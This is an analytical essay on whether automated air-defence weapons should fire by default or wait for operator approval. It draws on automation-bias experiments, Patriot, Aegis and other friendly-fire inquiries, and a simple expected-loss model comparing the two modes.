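The earlier estimates for air defence suggest that thirty seconds is enough for an informed veto, so lack of time alone is unlikely to explain these errors. The display may have contributed, because participants had to connect news in the chat box that a target was off the list with a veto box elsewhere on the screen.

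Other features of the experiment probably made supervision easier than it would be in service. Participants had two or three chances to make this error in each half-hour session, so they had reason to stay alert. An air defence crew may go years without a mistaken engagement. Participants also knew their targets in advance and did not have to identify fast tracks. But the simulation ran about four times faster than a real strike, which made the work harder.

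The experiment also did not test approval mode, in which the system prepares each shot and then waits for permission, so it can't show how that mode compares with default-on mode. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper came closer to this comparison in a 2002 study in which each operator supervised up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell, approval mode produced the best performance and situation awareness in that study, but a follow-up found no difference. Both studies changed the automation of flying, navigation and attack together, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the decision to fire.

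Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a system that acts unless vetoed may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it performs better overall. Their results justify caution but are too weak to show that such a system causes more wrongful attacks than one that acts only with an operator's approval.

### What people do with advice

Recent experiments are much larger, but they test how people respond to advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, and did this ten times. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer.

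Participants changed their answers after 23% of these recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI, while greater familiarity teaches them its limits. Changing an answer is not always automation bias, because half of the recommendations were correct and a participant who had made a mistake was right to follow those.

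In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time, the researchers separated good advice from bad and used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

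Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. In only the trials with wrong advice, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI far more common than excessive trust. The number of trials casts doubt on that figure. If 702 people each judge five easier pictures and get AI advice on 45% of them, that makes about 1,580 trials. The analysis covers about that many (1,592), so it apparently includes trials in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figures for following wrong advice avoid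 this problem because they include only participants who changed their answer.

The cadets' better result is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its students about AI and military decisions. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and they were better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The cadets still did better on the test after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, though this does not prove that training caused the difference. None of the participants took the test as an experienced air defence operator.

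The test also differs from supervising a default-on weapon in ways that probably made participants look more independent than real supervisors would be. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor usually sees the system's classification first. Half of the advice was wrong, so participants did not have months of good results that would lead them to trust it. As Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge, the design could not test errors of omission. Wrong answers in the survey endangered no one, although the deadlines of 7 and 10 seconds are realistic for some air defence engagements.

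Other experiments suggest that people sometimes trust AI too little. A researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The experiment found no evidence of automation bias. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which participants chose whether to shoot, and concludes that people may not consider an AI's input at all. By contrast, the Houston Herald covered a simulation of drone warfare in which participants who rated their AI partner as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

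An operator who distrusts a system can still fail to veto a wrong engagement, because distrust alone is not enough to identify which engagements are wrong. These results therefore do not mean that a sceptical operator would make default-on mode safe.

### Trained operators and unaided people

Air traffic controllers are a closer match for air defence operators, because they watch tracks for a living. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested them with an aid that warned when aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. With a reliable aid, controllers detected these conflicts sooner and more accurately than without one. With an imperfect aid, their performance fell significantly, so professional experience did not protect them from the effects of bad automation. However, the aid only gave warnings,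 and even if a controller missed one of its errors, no aircraft changed course until the controller gave an instruction.

The controllers' results with the reliable aid also support a common defence of automation, that people working alone make mistakes too. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had clear pictures and no time limit, but they identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the manual group did its own firing and still destroyed wrong targets. A crew that had to identify every track unaided might well shoot at more friendly aircraft and miss more missiles.

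This is a good argument for automating the detection and classification of tracks, which both modes already do, so it doesn't favor either one. To compare the modes, researchers would have to give trained crews the same tracks, display and time, and ask some to approve each shot and others to veto shots. Neither the drone experiments nor the surveys did this.

Combat might also change the results. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that fear, injury, fatigue and the loss of a team leader can lead people to make different decisions from the same information. Military exercises come closer to those conditions, but organisers may not measure how well operators supervise the system. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) describes a four-day exercise in which AI software helped operators choose targets faster and with less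 mental effort. Faster decisions don't show that supervision was good, because an operator could also decide faster by quickly accepting a wrong target.

### Training on failures

After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the Army added similar incidents to its training. According to Hawley, it also taught operators to question how the system had classified a track. This should help operators recognise at least the failures the Army already knows about. But he found that training had not become much longer and still fell short of what research on expertise recommends for such a complex job. In his view, a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

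Trainers need to choose carefully how often the simulated system fails. If half of the tracks in an exercise are false, operators will learn to veto too readily. If one in 100 is false, an exercise with 20 engagements will usually contain no failures. A reasonable compromise is to hold some sessions full of failures, so that operators learn what failures look like, and then long sessions with very few, so that they practise waiting. Instructors should record the mistaken engagements each operator misses and the correct ones they stop.

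Operators also need to know how reliable the system is. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from sources described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% from sources still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This information is useful only if it applies to the operator's situation, since a system that has done well in tests over open sea may deserve much less trust near a busy airport.

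### Showing reasons and doubts

A display can show why the system has classed a track as hostile, but showing only those reasons may make a wrong classification more convincing. For the friendly fighter, the system could truthfully list the five criteria that the aircraft meets, and each would support the mistake. Evidence against the classification would be more useful, such as that the aircraft took off from the carrier an hour ago or gave valid replies until ten minutes ago. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, a note in the veto box that the target was no longer on the list might have prevented some of the errors.

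Kahn and her co-authors cite research that supports this approach. It found that the best designs encourage people to check a system's answer independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The experiment in the Carnegie Endowment article shows why researchers should measure this directly. More detailed information removed the gap between participants' willingness to act on human and automated intelligence, but being more willing to approve strikes doesn't mean people judge better which ones to approve.

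The system could also flag tracks it has classified with low confidence, so that operators know where to look. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, calls for more research on alerts that indicate how likely a danger is. However, a weapon system may misidentify a track with high confidence. A flag based on the same five criteria would not appear for the friendly fighter, and operators who relied on the flags might then check the fighter less carefully than if there were no flags at all.

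The designers also have to decide how much doubt should trigger a flag. Controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's study tended to do worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that gave false alarms, but the difference was only marginally significant, so it is a weak reason to prefer too many flags. In a raid, every unnecessary flag also takes time the operator needs for other tracks. A combined design could hold fire on flagged tracks until an operator approves and fire by default at the rest. This would at least reserve the operator's few decisions for tracks the system has marked as doubtful.

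### Giving each operator fewer tracks

Cummings and Mitchell noticed that some overloaded participants concentrated on one or two drones and temporarily neglected the rest, while others tried to supervise all four and missed most of their deadlines. The first approach worked better. An air defence operator can't neglect tracks as safely, though, because an incoming missile won't wait, whereas a drone can often circle until the operator is ready.

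Dividing the tracks among several people may be safer. In the earlier example of six slow missiles, one operator has about 10 seconds for each. Two operators would have about 20 seconds, which is probably enough for an informed veto. Against six fast missiles, even three operators would have only about 5 seconds per missile.

Extra operators can also help with failures of attention. Mitchell and colleagues found that most of the drones' waiting time arose because the participant hadn't realised that a drone needed something, rather than because the participant was busy with another drone. This lack of awareness accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busy one. They concluded that the need to stay aware of events firmly limits how many vehicles one person can supervise.

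During a quiet watch, however, dividing the tracks among operators could make the job harder, because each operator would have even less to do and would see mistaken engagements even less often. A commander could instead keep a small team on watch and add operators when an attack seems likely. The added operators would have to start well before the first missile appeared, because they would need time to learn what was flying nearby before they could judge a track.

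## What happened when defaults and overrides failed

Militaries usually keep secret how crews use a weapon, but accident inquiries often publish the details. In the best-documented cases, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The evidence that automatic fire went wrong is much stronger for the F/A-18, although people debating autonomous weapons often cite both shootdowns as examples.

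### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet (5,500 m). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's findings.

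The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

According to the British board, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to launch the missile, and they launched it. The battery therefore seems to have been in approval mode, although the published summary doesn't name the setting. Bode and Watts quote an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, "made the call". The board also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery was working without its own link to headquarters, not that the missile launched itself.

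Other evidence makes it less certain which mode the battery that hit the Tornado was in. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, described the operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic". That description covered the whole force, so it doesn't show that this battery was in automatic mode.

Accounts also differ on how long operators had to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, while the British board gave one minute. The two figures may measure different things, for example the time since the track first appeared and the time since it was classified as a threat. The difference matters because, by the earlier estimates, an operator can make an informed decision in a minute but not in 10 seconds.

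Several things had to go wrong before the crew saw a threat on its screen:

- **The rule was too broad.** Programmers had based Patriot's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base met them.
- **The Tornado's IFF had a fault.** Its encrypted transponder passed a ground check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The likeliest cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning.
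- **The battery lacked some of the codes.** It could send encrypted queries but hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- **The battery had a poor view of the air traffic.** Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
- **The planned route ignored the Patriots.** The Tornado followed the published heights and speeds for returning aircraft, but the planners had not taken the positions and likely firing arcs of the batteries into account.

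The missing codes may have mattered less than other factors, because if the whole transponder had lost power, it couldn't have answered an unencrypted query either. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials said the transponder failure had caused the misidentification, and its investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

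The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An operator in approval mode would therefore probably have saved the aircraft by doing nothing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they had learned to approve promptly. In default-on mode, the system would probably also have fired, unless an operator had doubted the track and stopped the shot.

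A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, called the crew inexperienced, while the British board considered it fully trained. Both could be right, since the board also found that the training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms, so a soldier could complete it without practising the decision this crew faced with the Tornado.

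### The US Navy F/A-18

Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq on 2 April 2003 as he was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

By then, Patriot units had their launchers on standby. Commanders had ordered this after the Tornado shootdown to allow a second look at each track.

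The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events that Central Command published 20 months after the shootdown. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Because the three posts agreed, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

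This confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. Suppose each battery mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in every 1,000 aircraft it detects. If the errors are unrelated, both batteries will misidentify the same aircraft only once in a million. But if the same software flaw or radio interference causes both errors, the second report adds almost no evidence. Operators need to know whether the errors could share a cause, and they can't learn that from two matching reports on a screen.

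According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to shoot. According to the investigation, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's account better because it describes an order about the launcher's condition. Some of the people involved may still have expected a launch while others did not.

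It is also unclear what the radar had detected. Central Command said the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley gave the same account in 2007. Ten years later, he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. In this account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached, searched for the missile, and found White's aircraft instead. If so, the crew may never have known it was shooting at a plane, and a better rule for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White.

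The operators had one override left after launch, because a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to order an abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley objected that the board was judging with hindsight. The director would have had to notice that the launch was unintended, recognise that the track was false and order the abort before the interceptor arrived. Central Command told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted.

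Approval mode might well have prevented this shootdown. Once a launcher was ready, the system would have waited for the operators to approve the shot, and the director had not yet meant to fire. The operators were so confident that they might have approved it anyway.

### How many of the 2003 engagements were automatic

US Patriot units fired at eleven tracks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. Published sources establish that the system fired automatically at the F/A-18, while the evidence suggests that a crew chose to fire at the Tornado. Most of the missile engagements were probably automatic, based on the Defense Science Board's description of the protocol and Hawley's account of the batteries' settings, but neither source gives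 the mode for each engagement.

Both the successes and the failures belong in the assessment. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, though the board thought their short range made them somewhat demanding targets.

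The two shootdowns amounted to one for every 20,500 of the 41,000 coalition sorties, an error rate that a weapons tester might consider very low. They also made up nearly one in five engagements, because there were only nine real missiles to shoot at. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 batteries could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could happen more than once.

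A different kind of disaster nearly happened between the two shootdowns, when a Patriot battery drew American fire just by locking its radar on to an aircraft. The Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Central Command reported no US casualties. The Defense Science Board later wrote that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

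### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, Hawley led an Army Research Laboratory project on the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre. Vane was worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation". The researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years before the war. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left operators the rest, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes, but the crews' training and procedures didn't cover the problem. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users came to believe it wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles.

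Training reinforced this belief. Crews practised setting up the equipment and following fixed routines, and examiners passed them if they did both correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the posts that controlled engagements. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

Hawley has a personal stake in this explanation. He warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper that it was heading for trouble with automatic mode, and an Army investigator later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This counts in favour of his theory, because he didn't devise it to fit the accidents. But a prediction that accidents will happen some day is hard to prove wrong, and Hawley concedes that researchers in his field are much better at predicting the kinds of error than their timing or number. He also criticises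 his own colleagues, whose assessments of Patriot kept focusing on controls and displays as the operator's job changed.

CBS-11 News (2004) also found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. Its reporter Robert Riggs, who had been embedded with a Patriot battery, said operators had wondered whether some tracks were real. If so, not all operators trusted the system in the way Hawley describes, but those who doubted it had little training in how to act on their doubts.

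The other inquiries put more weight on equipment. The Defense Science Board listed the poor performance of encrypted IFF first, then the lack of a shared picture of the air traffic, and then Patriot's operating philosophy. The IFF problem had already appeared in exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

These explanations are compatible. A working transponder on the Tornado would have prevented the engagement however badly the Army had trained the crew, and a crew that had learned to look for false alarms might have waited long enough for the track to change. Better IFF would probably have helped White less if the track was false, because no aircraft would have been at the track's position to reply.

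### What changed after 2003

The Army first responded by moving away from automatic fire. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that a briefing on the war's lessons recommended operating Patriot manually, setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft and avoiding batteries that worked on their own. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force had also barred the batteries from firing without its permission.

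Patriot did not fire again during that campaign, so the new restrictions were never really tested. Hawley thought it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, because a battery might not have gotten permission in time. The restrictions had lowered the risk to friendly pilots but increased it for the people Patriot was defending.

The British made changes on their side. The head of the air force's Strike Command recommended that every crew test its aircraft's IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. A crew that knew its IFF had failed could then use the procedures for aircraft without IFF, whatever mode the Patriots were in.

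The US Army later changed Patriot's software and tried a new battalion-level command post, which would bring together more information and take over the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van. Hawley compares the post to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The challenge was to show that more people with better information could still decide in time.

In a 2006 operational test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Lost tracks and broken network connections, which had contributed to the errors in Iraq, also recurred. Because the crews were poorly prepared, it is hard to tell how much the new equipment helped, but the Army could not have concluded from this test that it had solved the problem.

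Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests despite the later changes to training, particularly when events departed from the script. Routine postings also moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert at managing an air battle.

### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

Two earlier cases in the Persian Gulf show what can happen when people, rather than the weapon system, decide whether to fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles into the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had watched the aircraft for an hour, according to Bode and Watts, and the captain had decided not to engage it. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire.

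The Stark's crew had far more time than a Patriot crew, but most of it passed before the attack began. Holding fire on the aircraft was defensible, since Iraq was not at war with the United States, but the ship needed a separate rule for missiles. With Phalanx in automatic mode, the captain could have continued to hold fire on the aircraft while the gun defended against anything it launched. This might not have stopped both Exocets, because a single gun can't cover every direction, but it would have given the crew a better chance than leaving the gun on standby.

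The Navy loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf after the attack and expected captains to act on a perceived threat before it was too late. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the plane.

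The Vincennes had the Aegis system, but Rogers made the decision to fire. He made it about four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar, while also directing a gun battle. The Pentagon's investigators called this an extremely short time, though it was many times longer than the seconds available against a fast missile.

Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, while people in the ship's combat information centre told Rogers that it was descending towards them. A senior air defence officer could have checked the altitude on a display but didn't. The confusion may have come from the way Aegis handled track numbers. It first gave the airliner number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using for it. Aegis then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy attack aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away, so anyone who asked about 4474 could have received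 that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

The crew also sent radio warnings and took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. But the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to those channels, and silence was just as consistent with a civilian flight. The captain of the Sides, which received the same radar data, decided that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. He was not under the same pressure as Rogers, but his decision shows that the available information supported a different conclusion.

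Whether Aegis would have shot down the airliner in default-on mode depends on the firing rule. Under a narrow rule for sea-skimming missiles, it would not have fired on a climbing Airbus. Under a broad rule for any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and did not answer, it would have fired, perhaps sooner than Rogers did. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so under a rule for F-14s it would have fired only if a person had misidentified the airliner as one.

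The Navy spent seven years on research after the shootdown and redesigned parts of the Aegis display to remove obvious sources of error. This was a sensible response to the confusion over altitude, but it did less about the pressure that the attack on the Stark had created, which made a captain more likely to see an uncertain track as another attack.

### Crews working without a wider picture

On 17 July 2014, a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. A Buk battery normally has a search radar vehicle, a command vehicle and one or more launchers, but investigators found that the launcher that fired was operating alone in a field. Its crew would have seen an aircraft at about 33,000 feet without the civilian traffic data that could identify it. The launcher's operating mode is unknown, but Bode and Watts cite experts who consider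 automatic or semi-automatic operation possible.

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Its air defence network had warned the battery several times that cruise missiles were coming.

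By the Iranian account, the operator mistook the airliner for a missile and tried to get permission to fire, but jamming or heavy network traffic kept the request from getting through. The operator had about 10 seconds to decide and fired without an answer. If the rule was to wait for permission, the operator should have held fire. In practice, the failed link had the same effect as a coordinator's silence under passive clearance.

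Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because they also cite a description of the automatic mode in which the Tor targets everything it does not recognise as friendly. A system set up that way might have fired at the airliner without classifying it as a missile.

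The battery that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem, because its link to headquarters ran through another unit. In each case, people elsewhere had information that could have identified the aircraft. Changing the default would have helped only if the crew had held fire whenever it lost contact with those people, and then it could not have responded to a real attack.

### Two accidents with guns

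On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx close-in gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

An operator could hardly have stopped that burst once it began. Approval mode would have let someone on the Jarrett consider what lay behind the target, but the delay would have been dangerous if the track had been a missile. Blocking fire in the Missouri's direction beforehand would have prevented the accident without slowing the gun's response in other directions, as long as the crew updated the blocked area as both ships moved.

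In October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha. Military investigators blamed a mechanical failure that let the gun swing out of its safe firing area. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, and the accident is still sometimes cited as a case of a robotic weapon firing on its crew. If the investigators were right, the gun did not choose a target, and the accident provides little evidence about default-on fire. It does show the value of a physical stop on the mounting, which can work when neither the software nor an operator's command can control the gun.

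### The Red Sea

Warships defending merchant vessels against Houthi attacks from Yemen have faced enemy missiles and friendly aircraft in the same airspace. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone that its crew had tried and failed to identify. The drone survived because both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea, not because of an override.

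In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier it was escorting. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Central Command's statement that both of the jet's crew ejected safely. The Gettysburg also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped.

In an investigation published a year later, the Navy attributed the shot to a decision by the ship's captain, not an automatic launch, and judged that decision unreasonable given the information available to the ship as a whole. The crew had mistaken jets returning to their carrier for incoming anti-ship missiles. Approval mode gave the captain a chance to catch the error, but it could not help once the captain believed the track was hostile.

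### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table is a judgement about what would probably have happened, not a finding of the inquiries.

| Case | How firing began | Time to decide | Missed chance to prevent the harm | Would the other default have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | The ship did not fire | An hour watching the aircraft, far less after it fired | Switching on the gun | Probably |
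| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Captain's decision | About 4 minutes | Checking the altitude | Only with a narrow rule |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | Seconds at most | Blocking fire towards the Missouri | Probably |
| Tornado, 2003 | Apparently the crew's decision | About 1 minute, or under 10 seconds | Waiting for the track to change | Probably not |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic once a launcher was ready | Unclear | Leaving launchers on standby, or aborting in flight | Quite possibly |
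| Flight 752, 2020 | Probably the operator's decision | About 10 seconds | Holding fire without permission | Probably not |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain's decision | Unclear | Recognising the returning jets | Probably not |

This table is not a reliable guide to how often either mode fails. A shootdown that kills a friendly pilot or a planeload of civilians leads to an inquiry, while a successful intercept may get one sentence in a press release that doesn't mention the mode. In January 2024, for example, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. If the gun fired automatically, default-on mode worked at a range where approval might have come too late, but a list of accidents would not include the intercept.

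Near misses are also under-reported. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War of Patriots in automatic mode almost engaging friendly aircraft, but nobody has published a count. A fair comparison of modes would need the number of engagements in each, the number of friendly aircraft nearby and the number of times an operator stopped a mistake. Even for the 2003 war, which inquiries examined unusually closely, the public record contains only some of this information.

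## When acting by default is the better design

Default-on mode contributed to some of these accidents, but it would probably have helped the Stark. The better mode for a given weapon depends on how likely its targets are to be real, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how often the operator would fail to decide in time. A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate how these factors combine.

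### A model of the undecided operator

Suppose a system has classed a track as hostile and is ready to fire at it. Let:

- p be the chance that the target is a real threat;
- M be the loss if a real threat gets through;
- F be the loss from firing at a false target, such as a friendly aircraft;
- s_h be the chance that the operator does nothing in time when the threat is real;
- s_f be the chance that the operator does nothing in time when the target is false.

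"Does nothing" here means the operator reaches no decision. An operator who decides gets the same result in either mode. For example, an operator who wants to fire approves the shot in approval mode and lets it proceed in default-on mode. If operators judge targets equally well in both modes, the default changes the outcome only when they reach no decision.

In approval mode, an undecided operator lets real threats through, at an average loss of p·M·s_h per target. In default-on mode, an undecided operator lets the system fire at false targets, at an average loss of (1 − p)·F·s_f. Default-on mode is therefore better when:

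p·M·s_h > (1 − p)·F·s_f

M should include only the harm that firing would prevent. If an interceptor stops seven missiles in ten, M is 70% of the damage from a hit.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies the same kind of reasoning to the broader choice of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and weighs those errors by how serious they are and how common failures are.

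Here are two cases, with s_h and s_f equal in each:

| | Ship under attack | Crowded airspace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threat is real (p) | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Loss if a threat gets through (M) | 100 | 20 |
| Loss from a false engagement (F) | 5 | 200 |
| Chance that the operator does nothing (s) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average loss from indecision, approval mode | 76 | 0.4 |
| Average loss from indecision, default-on mode | 0.2 | 16 |

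The ship is at war with no friendly aircraft nearby, so a false engagement mostly wastes an interceptor. Default-on mode would still be better for the ship even if a false engagement were 100 times as bad. In the crowded airspace, the threat is a small drone, but a false engagement could hit an airliner. Approval mode would still be better there even if the drone could do 30 times as much damage.

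### Why speed alone does not settle the question

When s_h and s_f are equal, they cancel out, and default-on mode is better when p is greater than F/(M + F). That threshold is about 5% for the ship and 91% for the crowded airspace, however little time the operator has.

Suppose the targets in the crowded airspace become so fast that the operator does nothing 80% of the time instead of 10%. The average loss rises from 0.4 to 3.2 in approval mode and from 16 to 128 in default-on mode. Time pressure makes the choice of default matter more, but approval mode is still better.

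People often argue that a system must fire by default when an attack is too fast for a person to respond to, but this holds only if the target is likely enough to be real or if firing by mistake would do little enough harm. Speed can help show that a target is real, since few harmless objects fly at 900 m/s just above the sea, but it shows much less when the object is flying at 50 m/s.

A US system that defends bases against rockets and mortar bombs shows that approval mode can be practical even when there is little time. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the system automatically creates a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator then confirms each target before the gun fires. Mistakes are dangerous because the system often protects air bases, where a wrong shot could hit a friendly aircraft.

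Operators may also fail to decide more often on false targets than on real ones, because a false target can present some evidence that fits a threat and some that doesn't. If M and F are equal, but operators fail to decide on 60% of false targets and only 20% of real ones, the threshold for default-on mode rises from 50% to 75%.

Commanders can easily overestimate p, because even an accurate system can give mostly false warnings when real threats are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all. In the crowded airspace, where most warnings are false, an operator might therefore be undecided far more than 10% of the time.

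The Patriot record from 2003 gives a rough value for p. Nine of the eleven tracks (82%) that Patriot units fired at were real missiles. At that rate, if operators are equally likely to be undecided about a missile and a friendly aircraft, default-on mode is better when shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. That could be true for a missile heading for a crowded camp, but not for one heading for empty desert. The estimate is based on very few engagements and leaves out tracks that the system classed as hostile but nobody fired at.

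### Launches that an operator can recall

If an operator can recall a weapon with probability r, the expected loss from a false engagement falls from F to (1 − r)·F. In the crowded airspace, a 90% chance of recall cuts the average loss in default-on mode from 16 to 1.6, which is still four times the loss in approval mode. Default-on mode is better only if the chance of recall is above 97.5%.

This figure is hard to reach, because r is the chance that an operator who did nothing before launch will act successfully afterwards, which depends on more than the reliability of the radio link. An operator who needed ten more seconds to identify an airliner might recall the interceptor, but one who was watching another screen probably won't. The operator may also mistakenly recall an interceptor aimed at a real missile, which adds to the losses in default-on mode.

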